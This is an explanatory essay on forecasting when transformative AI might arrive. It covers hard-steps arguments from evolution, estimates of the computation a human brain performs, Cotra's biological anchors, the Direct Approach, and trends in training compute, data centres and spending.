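The dates in the fossil record provide a second kind of evidence. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve is surprisingly close to the Earth's total habitable period, even though mutation and selection determine the first and nuclear reactions in the Sun determine the second. If evolution typically needed far less time than this, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it typically needed far more, intelligence would never evolve on most planets, and where it did, it would probably appear late in the planet's habitable period. Carter thought it would be too much of a coincidence for the typical time to be close to the Earth's habitable period, so he concluded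 that evolution typically needs far longer than a planet stays habitable.

He explained the long wait by proposing that intelligence requires a small number of hard steps, each expected to take longer than the planet remains habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the odd behaviour of such steps with locks. People each have an hour to open a series of locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. If there is just one lock and it takes ten hours on average, the few people who open it within the hour take about 29.5 minutes on average. If it takes a hundred hours on average, far fewer people succeed, but their average time is almost 30 minutes. Making the lock ten times harder barely changes the times we hear about.

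Several hard steps work in the same way. If a step has a constant chance λ of happening per unit of time, the probability density for a wait of length *t* is

λe^(−λ*t*).

For a hard step, λ*t* remains small throughout the planet's habitable period, so the exponential stays near 1 and the density stays near λ. Every waiting time that fits within the period is therefore about equally likely. With *n* hard steps in sequence, the joint density is close to the product of their λs, whatever the dates, and that product cancels when we consider only planets where every step succeeded. The dates then behave like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *L*, the habitable period. They divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and each gap has the same average length, *L*/(*n* + 1). The hard steps can differ in difficulty by a factor of a million without affecting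 this average.

If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and 1.1 billion remain, the formula suggests about four hard steps. Carter originally allowed only one or two, because he expected the biosphere to last another five billion years.

The same reasoning limits how many hard steps there can have been. The chance that all *n* points fall in the first 80 percent of the line is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21 percent for seven steps, about 1 percent for twenty, and practically zero for hundreds. The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. If there were seven and the last was human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is under 1 percent. For the period since the first primates, it is roughly 7 to 11 percent. Human intelligence may therefore have required one very unlikely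 step after the first primates, but probably not several.

### Rare life or a slow planet?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used Carter's argument to estimate how hard the steps were. They considered the origins of life, eukaryotic cells (the complex cells that make up animals and plants), sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. Their prior for the average time each transition would take gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from a rapid bacterial doubling time to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated on the fossil dates and corrected for the selection effect.

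The update lowered the probability that a planet like the Earth has a better than 1 percent chance of completing all four transitions from 18 percent to 0.03 percent. The dates are strong evidence against transitions that typically happen quickly, but they hardly distinguish a transition that takes a trillion years on average from one that takes a billion times longer. The probability taken from quick transitions is therefore spread over all the slow ones the prior includes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that, with three transitions, a forecaster could give 10 percent probability to intelligence having a better than one-in-ten chance, but only by assuming that no transition takes more than about 40 billion years on average. They consider such a limit unrealistic. That may be right, but it is a judgement about biology that the dates can't settle. They also report that adopting the self-indication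 assumption reverses their result.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps. A transition that seems to have happened once may have happened several times in lineages that left no trace, or the first lineage to make it may have filled the available niche and prevented others from following. For example, plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this event was unique. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, probably nobody would recognise them today.

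Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late because the Earth couldn't support them earlier. People need at least half of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 percent of the planet's history. If the lack of oxygen caused the delay, improbable events in biology aren't needed to explain Carter's coincidence. Mills and colleagues say that they haven't falsified the hard-steps model, only offered an alternative that scientists can test. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made fast transitions more probable, but with the same very wide prior, there was still a probability of over 60 percent that intelligent life had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising.

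Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any one transition might have waited for the right conditions. But he objects that this doesn't explain why the gaps between transitions are similar to each other and to the time the Earth has left, which the hard-steps model predicts. The model predicts only loosely similar gaps, though, because random dates are unevenly spaced. With five steps, the longest of the six gaps averages about 41 percent of the total time and the shortest about 3 percent. The gaps between the five candidates that Mills and colleagues examined differ only by a factor of two or three, which is more regular than we would expect from random dates. Hanson also objects that we see no sign of other civilisations. Without hard steps behind us, some other barrier has to explain that, either in the starting conditions of planets or in our own future.

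Recent evidence favours a quick start to life, the first step towards intelligence. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allowed for the selection effect and found odds of about 13 to 1 that life emerges rapidly under Earth-like conditions, if the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. Older evidence from microfossils gave odds of only 3 to 1.

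### Which steps matter to engineers

Most of this dispute concerns how common intelligent life is rather than how hard AI is to build. Engineers who have computers don't need to recreate the origin of life or the eukaryotic cell. If all the improbable steps came before the first nervous systems, civilisations could be extremely rare and AI could still be fairly easy to build.

The hard steps that would matter are those that produced intelligence itself. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the origins of the genetic code and symbolic language were the two truly hard transitions. In both, the code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. Their claim that the path through such a transition is narrow remains a conjecture. Even if they are right about language,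 engineers don't have to invent it from nothing, because they can train a model on text that people have already written. But everything else that separates people from crows may not be as easy to supply.

For someone who rejects the self-indication assumption, the evolutionary record counts against theories on which intelligence needs a long series of lucky discoveries, particularly between the first simple brains and clever animals. It doesn't rule out that the first nervous system was very improbable, or that one step near the end was. Shulman and Bostrom describe the result as a mixed picture, with perhaps moderate support for the premise that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

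### The cost of running evolution again

If that premise is true, the argument from evolutionary algorithms still works only if there is enough computing power to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much by counting neurons, since a program that selects for intelligence has to test how well each candidate brain works. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10²⁴, and raised this to 10²⁵ to include all other animals. They then assumed that computers would simulate a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, in one year.

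The result depends on how much detail the simulation of a neuron requires. A very simple model uses about 1,000 FLOP/s. The most detailed type they consider uses about 10¹⁰, and models that treat groups of neurons together might need only 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Their published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from these inputs:

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ (speed-up) × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

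With 1 FLOP/s per neuron, however, the same calculation gives 10³⁴, so the published lower end appears to be about three orders of magnitude too low. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to gain an order of magnitude. At that pace, a machine would reach 10³¹ after a century and 10³⁴ after about 120 years. (Ajeya Cotra later used a similar estimate, as a total rather than a rate, for one of her biological anchors.)

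Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution so closely. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and the energy and slow growth that intelligence requires often outweigh its benefits. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from being able to learn. Much of the selection in nature acted on other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could select for reasoning directly, set tests of gradually increasing difficulty, and judge a candidate without simulating its whole life.

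The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out the computing power needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which would be enormous if intelligence could evolve only in a physically realistic world, though Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary. It also assumes that simulating one planet would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, engineers who copied evolution blindly would need about a million runs, which adds six orders of magnitude to the estimate.

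Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the savings would come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 25 from the top of the range, 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, leaves 10¹⁹, the combined speed of 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵. Saving 5 from 10³⁴ leaves 10²⁹, ten billion times as much. They had no basis for choosing between such figures, so they relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't depend on an estimate of computing power but can't be used to predict a date.

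## How much computation might it take?

Forecasters have two main ways to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs. Some start from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, and adjust for the differences between living things and software. Others measure how AI models improve as they grow, and extrapolate to human performance. Both methods give estimates that range over many orders of magnitude.

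### The computation in a human brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) examines how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.

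We can work through a simple version. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals to another. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. That gives between

10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 2 = 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second.

If modelling each signal takes one FLOP, these figures are also the FLOP/s required. If it takes 100, the upper figure rises to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. Multiplying middling values (3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal per synapse every two seconds and 7 FLOP per signal) also gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

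The range is wide because the uncertainties multiply. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the signalling rate by a factor of 20. The FLOP per signal is even harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how much of a neuron's biology matters to what the brain can do.

Carlsmith checked this range with other methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work software can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales the computation up to the whole brain. He gives this method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature that minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each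 FLOP needed to replicate its work, matching it takes at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He also looked briefly at how much information moves around the brain, but did not vet the resulting estimates.

None of this gives the minimum computation needed, since the way to do a task that uses the least computation may not resemble the brain's way. Carlsmith also warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

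In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's range, but nobody could make it do what a brain does. The software was missing. In machine learning, software comes from training, and training a model takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition model that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but its developers used a billion times as much to train it.

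### From running a model to training it

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the brain estimate to ask how much computation it would have taken to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. For four of her six anchors she used the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α.

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. She estimated that a model using this much computation would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. This is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

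A model with *P* parameters needs *K* × *P*^α training examples. With α at about 0.8, ten times as many parameters require about six times as many examples.

*H* is the effective horizon, the subjective time a model must spend on each example before its trainers can tell whether it did better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait years for feedback on a decision. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

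With a horizon of about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, and the value of 1,700 that Cotra used for *K* in one of her examples, the model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples. The total is

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Her published median for this horizon is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower. She drew each input from a probability distribution, so the median need not equal the product of the central values.

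### The six anchors

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon around 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon around 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
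| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized network, horizon around 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor compares training a model to a person growing up. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because models learn from much more data than people do and babies are born with evolved abilities. GPT-3, for example, had processed text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, but was still less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. She then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, which moved the median up to 10²⁸ FLOP. She gave the anchor little weight because, if training were this cheap, some well-funded company would probably have built transformative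 AI already.

The three network anchors differ only in their horizon. A short horizon might be enough, because predicting what comes next might teach a model most of what it needs, and much paid work, such as customer service, comes in short, repetitive pieces. A long one might be necessary because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. That ability evolved over generations that lasted months or years, so training a model to have it might require examples just as long.

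Cotra put the most weight on medium horizons because she saw several ways to shorten a long one. Trainers can reward early steps that usually lead to good results, as parents reward children for doing homework. They can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain those steps together. Skills learned over short periods may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although matches last around twenty.

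The average horizon depends heavily on how far skills carry over from short tasks to longer ones. In a simple model, Cotra assumed that a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but far fewer parameters. Evolution searched among genomes, which hold only about 750 million bytes yet produce large brains, rather than adjusting each synapse separately. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, but thought the genome's size might indicate how much a model has to learn from very long examples. She also had some evidence against this anchor. She estimated that training an ordinary network, smaller than a mouse's brain,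 to pick up new video games as quickly as people do would cost about $200 million. If only a genome's worth of parameters mattered, it would cost $2 million to $3 million, and somebody would probably have done it by 2020.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation going on in animals at any moment. She assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm, with about 10⁴ FLOP/s of nervous activity, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at once. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. (Later accounts differ. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, gives 10⁴⁵ and counts five anchors rather than six.)

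### Turning the anchors into one distribution

Each anchor has its own probability curve, usually several orders of magnitude wide. Cotra multiplied each curve by the anchor's weight and added the results. If *w* is an anchor's weight and *p*(*x*) is the chance under that anchor that *x* FLOP would be enough, the overall chance is

*w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*x*) + … + *w*₆*p*₆(*x*).

The remaining 10 percent stands for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, and adds nothing to the sum.

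The sum is easier to follow if we put each anchor's whole weight at its median. A run of 10³² FLOP is then enough only if the lifetime or short-horizon anchor is right, so it has a 25 percent chance of being enough. That chance rises to 35 percent at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, 65 percent at 3 × 10³⁴, 80 percent at 10³⁸ and 90 percent at 10⁴¹. The real curve rises smoothly through roughly the same points.

This procedure averages probabilities rather than quantities of computation. A weighted average of the medians would be about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, almost all of it from the evolution anchor, even though that anchor has only a tenth of the weight.

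Before adding the curves, Cotra also adjusted them to reflect that transformative AI did not exist in 2020. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used to train the StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others. She then derived a median date of around 2050 from the combined curve and forecasts of growth in the supply of computation.

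### Extrapolating from language models

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that Cotra's framework had too many free inputs and made no testable predictions about the years before human-level AI. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from measurements of language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

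A model's loss measures how badly it predicts real text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted this formula to many training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. (α here is a different constant from Cotra's.) *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The rest, *L* − *E*, is the gap between the model's writing and people's.

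Barnett and Besiroglu used this gap to estimate how much text an ideal judge would have to read to decide whether a model or a person wrote it. Each token moves the natural logarithm of the judge's odds by *L* − *E* on average. Going from even odds to 90 percent confidence means odds of 9 to 1, a change of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the judge needs roughly 2.2/(*L* − *E*) tokens. Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained using its formula, had a gap of about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need about nine tokens. Human judges need more because they miss most of the clues. Epoch AI, which published an interactive version of the method, polled its staff and settled on a median slowdown factor of 53, which means a human expert would need nearly 500 tokens.

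Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if a model could write whole scientific papers that experts couldn't tell from real ones, it would be at least as competent as the scientists it imitates. But a model could be that competent without being able to imitate them, just as a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use. Imitation is therefore harder than competence alone, so their method gives an upper bound on the computation that competence requires.

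Epoch AI's 80 percent range for how much text the model must produce without being detected is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint near 21,000. A typical paper has about 5,600. At the midpoint, with a slowdown of 53, the gap has to shrink to about 0.0055, or one forty-fifth of Chinchilla's. Under the fitted formula, each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the gap by about 30 percent, so nearly eleven such increases are needed. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which puts the requirement at roughly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Because this result is an upper bound, Epoch AI cuts the number of orders of magnitude between it and 10²⁵ FLOP by two sevenths, which gives about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. These two totals are rough calculations from the midpoints, not Epoch AI's published medians.

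The Direct Approach has fewer inputs than the anchors, but its result is very sensitive to them. Because the gap closes so slowly, a tenfold change in the slowdown factor changes the requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thought the factor could easily lie anywhere between 10 and 290, which alone makes the requirement uncertain by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that a formula fitted to internet text still holds for training runs billions of times larger.

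Its advantage is that researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty by experiment, while no comparable experiment could show whether the genome is a better anchor than the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's would measure the slowdown. They also suggest applying the method to chess and Go, where we already know how much computation programs needed to master the game.

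### How close the largest training runs have come

The largest training run in 2023 used about 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, are above 10²⁶ FLOP. Figures for the leading models of 2026 are harder to find, but the largest runs have reached about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective.

We can't compare that number directly with Cotra's medians, because they are based on 2020 algorithms. The same retrospective estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Over six years, that is a factor of about 700, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about 40 times the lifetime anchor's median. The short-horizon median is still about 30 times larger than the run, the genome median 8,000 times and the medium-horizon median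 80,000 times. The long-horizon and evolution medians are hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of times larger. For the Direct Approach, which is based on 2023 algorithms, the remaining gap is a factor of about 5,000 after Epoch AI's adjustment.

So the lifetime anchor now looks worse than it did in 2020, though it carried only 5 percent of the weight. Astral Codex Ten also rules out the short-horizon anchor, arguing that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But this confuses the length of the tasks a system can complete with the length of the examples it learned from. A model trained mainly to predict the next token can complete tasks that take a person an hour, which suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer work better than Cotra feared. Developers have also trained recent models on longer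 tasks, however, so the evidence is mixed. And nobody has yet trained a model with the effective compute that the short-horizon anchor requires.

### Are brains and worms any guide?

A basic objection is that brains and trained networks use computation too differently for us to learn much about one from the other. Cotra's own examples show how large the difference can be. By her estimate, animal brains collectively perform more computation in a single second than DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Training can therefore be far more efficient than evolution, though it looks inefficient compared with a human childhood, given GPT-3's 3,000 years of reading. An anchor can evidently be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction, and the correct adjustment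 may vary from task to task.

Nematodes supply nearly all of the 10⁴¹ FLOP, and it is hard to see how their nervous activity contributed to the design of the human brain. Cotra also used the population of all living nematodes, an entire phylum, as the number of our ancestors alive at any given time, though those ancestors belonged to a single species. With 10¹⁵ ancestors alive at once instead of 10²¹, the total falls to 10³⁵ FLOP. Like Shulman and Bostrom, Cotra thought that engineers could improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations. She left the figure high partly because it omits other computation, such as simulating the DNA of animals that had hardly any neurons.

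Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for decades, distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change had happened by 2026 and that the scaling laws had mostly held. However, since about 2024 developers have also improved performance by letting models compute for longer before they answer, and a requirement stated only in training FLOP doesn't include that computation.

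### Does averaging the anchors help?

Astral Codex Ten defends the average, even if the individual anchors are doubtful, because the high and low ones cancel out. The result is close to the estimate from using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders stress-test forecasts based on computation. We can do a rough test with the simplified distribution above, which puts each anchor's whole weight at its median. Its midpoint is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Removing the evolution anchor, or lowering it to 10³⁵ FLOP to correct for the nematodes, doesn't change the midpoint. Neither does removing the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so the defence works to this extent.

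But the midpoint is stable mainly because the medium-horizon anchor has 30 percent of the weight and lies in the middle. Without it, exactly half of the remaining probability lies at or below 3 × 10³³ and half at or above 10³⁸, so the midpoint could be anywhere in between. The weights also come from Cotra's judgement. She gave an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but said she could see how someone might put that chance closer to one third, which would move the midpoint above 10³⁸.

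Averaging also can't remove an error that the anchors share. When people guess the weight of an ox, their errors are largely independent and tend to cancel, but five of Cotra's six anchors depend on the same estimate of the brain's computation. Suppose a transformative model needs only a hundredth of the computation per second that Cotra assumed, which is well within the uncertainty about the brain. *F* falls by a factor of 100, and *P* falls with it, so the network anchors also need about 40 times fewer training examples and their medians drop by a factor of 4,000. The genome and lifetime anchors drop by a factor of 100, and the midpoint of the whole distribution falls to just under 10³¹.

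In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms but values the anchors as rough limits on when transformative AI could arrive. His defence therefore doesn't depend on the errors cancelling. Even if the complaint about nematodes is right and the evolution anchor is an overestimate, it can still serve as an upper limit. That limit is wrong only if engineers need more computation than all those animals performed, and Cotra put the chance of that at about 10 percent.

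## How fast is computing power growing, and what could stop it?

Most of the biological anchors are still well above the compute used in the largest training runs. The time needed to close these gaps depends partly on how quickly developers can increase training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute grows tenfold in 17 months and a thousandfold in a little over four years.

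### Where the growth comes from

A developer can put more computation into a training run by spending more per day, by buying chips that do more per dollar, or by letting the run last longer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a leading run grows 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these give

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

The length of the run is already part of the 3.5, because a longer run costs more. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Spending per day of training has therefore grown about 2.5-fold a year, and

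2.5 × 1.4 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

One can also estimate growth by counting chips instead of dollars. In an analysis that starts in 2018, Epoch AI found that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the computing power used in training grew 3.65-fold a year. That is below the 4.17-fold growth Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different facts about different models. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three figures, the product was 4.27. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies 1.5 for hardware by 2.5 for investment to get about fourfold growth.

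These rates are less certain for recent years because the leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that most compute figures for the largest recent runs are informal estimates, and that the 90 percent interval for growth in 2022 to 2024 alone is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Data on closed models are even scarcer after early 2025, so applying the fivefold rate to late 2026 is mostly extrapolation.

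Run length will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and thinks longer runs make little economic sense. A laboratory that waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so a very long run loses to a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. Suppose the effective compute that a fixed daily budget buys grows by a factor *g* each year, and that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A run of *L* years then achieves an amount proportional to *L* × *g*^(−*L*), which is greatest when

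*L* = 1/ln *g*.

If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, *g* is about 4.5 and the best length for a training run is eight months. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, unless developers compensate by adding chips faster.

### The largest runs and data centres

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. xAI released the model in July 2025. If growth continued at fivefold a year, the record at the end of 2026 would be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This projection is a guess, but it is ten times the figure we compared with the anchors, so it would cut the remaining gaps by a factor of ten.

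Such a run is at least physically possible. The data centre with the most computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. Its capacity is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, it could perform

1.5 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In practice, SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, so it would have to stop nearly everything else there.

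The largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months. Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at its Hyperion site by January 2028. That is about 2.5 times as many as at Colossus 2, whereas the record would quadruple in fourteen months if the trend continued. Growth could be faster than this if another company has a larger site that isn't on Epoch's list, or slower if construction runs late.

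The ranking by electric power is slightly different. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 followed at 946, and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts expect it to level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to the same chart. These forecasts deserve little trust, because the consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

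### Why growth in spending ends first

Spending can't outgrow the economy for long. To see how soon that matters, suppose a company devotes a one-gigawatt data centre to a single 100-day run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of such a site at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. If the site lasts five years, it costs about $8.5 billion a year, so the run costs $2.3 billion. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and 1 percent of that is $1.2 trillion, roughly 500 times as much. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, the wait is

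ln(500) / ln(3.5) ≈ 5 years.

| Yearly growth in spending on one run | Run costs 1% of world output | Run costs 10% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2031 | 2033 |
| 2.5-fold | 2033 | 2036 |
| 1.7-fold | 2038 | 2042 |

We calculated these dates ourselves and ignored growth in world output, which would change most of them by a few months. The starting cost makes little difference. If today's largest run costs a tenth of what we assumed, the first date is less than two years later.

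Better chips don't require a growing share of the world's income. Genewein and colleagues note that computation per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, so a company with a fixed budget can still buy more computation each year. But with gains from chips alone, at 1.49-fold a year, a tenfold increase in training compute takes almost six years instead of 17 months.

The leading laboratories' computing power has so far grown faster than the world's total stock of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The OpenAI estimate is based on the electrical capacity the company disclosed. Estimates for its rivals are rougher, and the one for Google DeepMind ranges from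 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, their share reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the total.

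The total also depends on spending. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Hyperscalers have been raising their spending by 70 percent a year, and each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, which together would produce about that growth (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Another four years at 70 percent would take their capital spending from $777 billion to $6.5 trillion in 2030, about 5 percent of world output. If spending levels off, as analysts expect, new capacity will grow only as fast as chips improve. Epoch AI concludes that the current pace can't last unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. AI that did so might well count as transformative, so a forecaster can't assume that this growth would pay for the computing power needed to build it.

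### Power, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip production were the tightest constraints. If training compute grows four- or fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2029.

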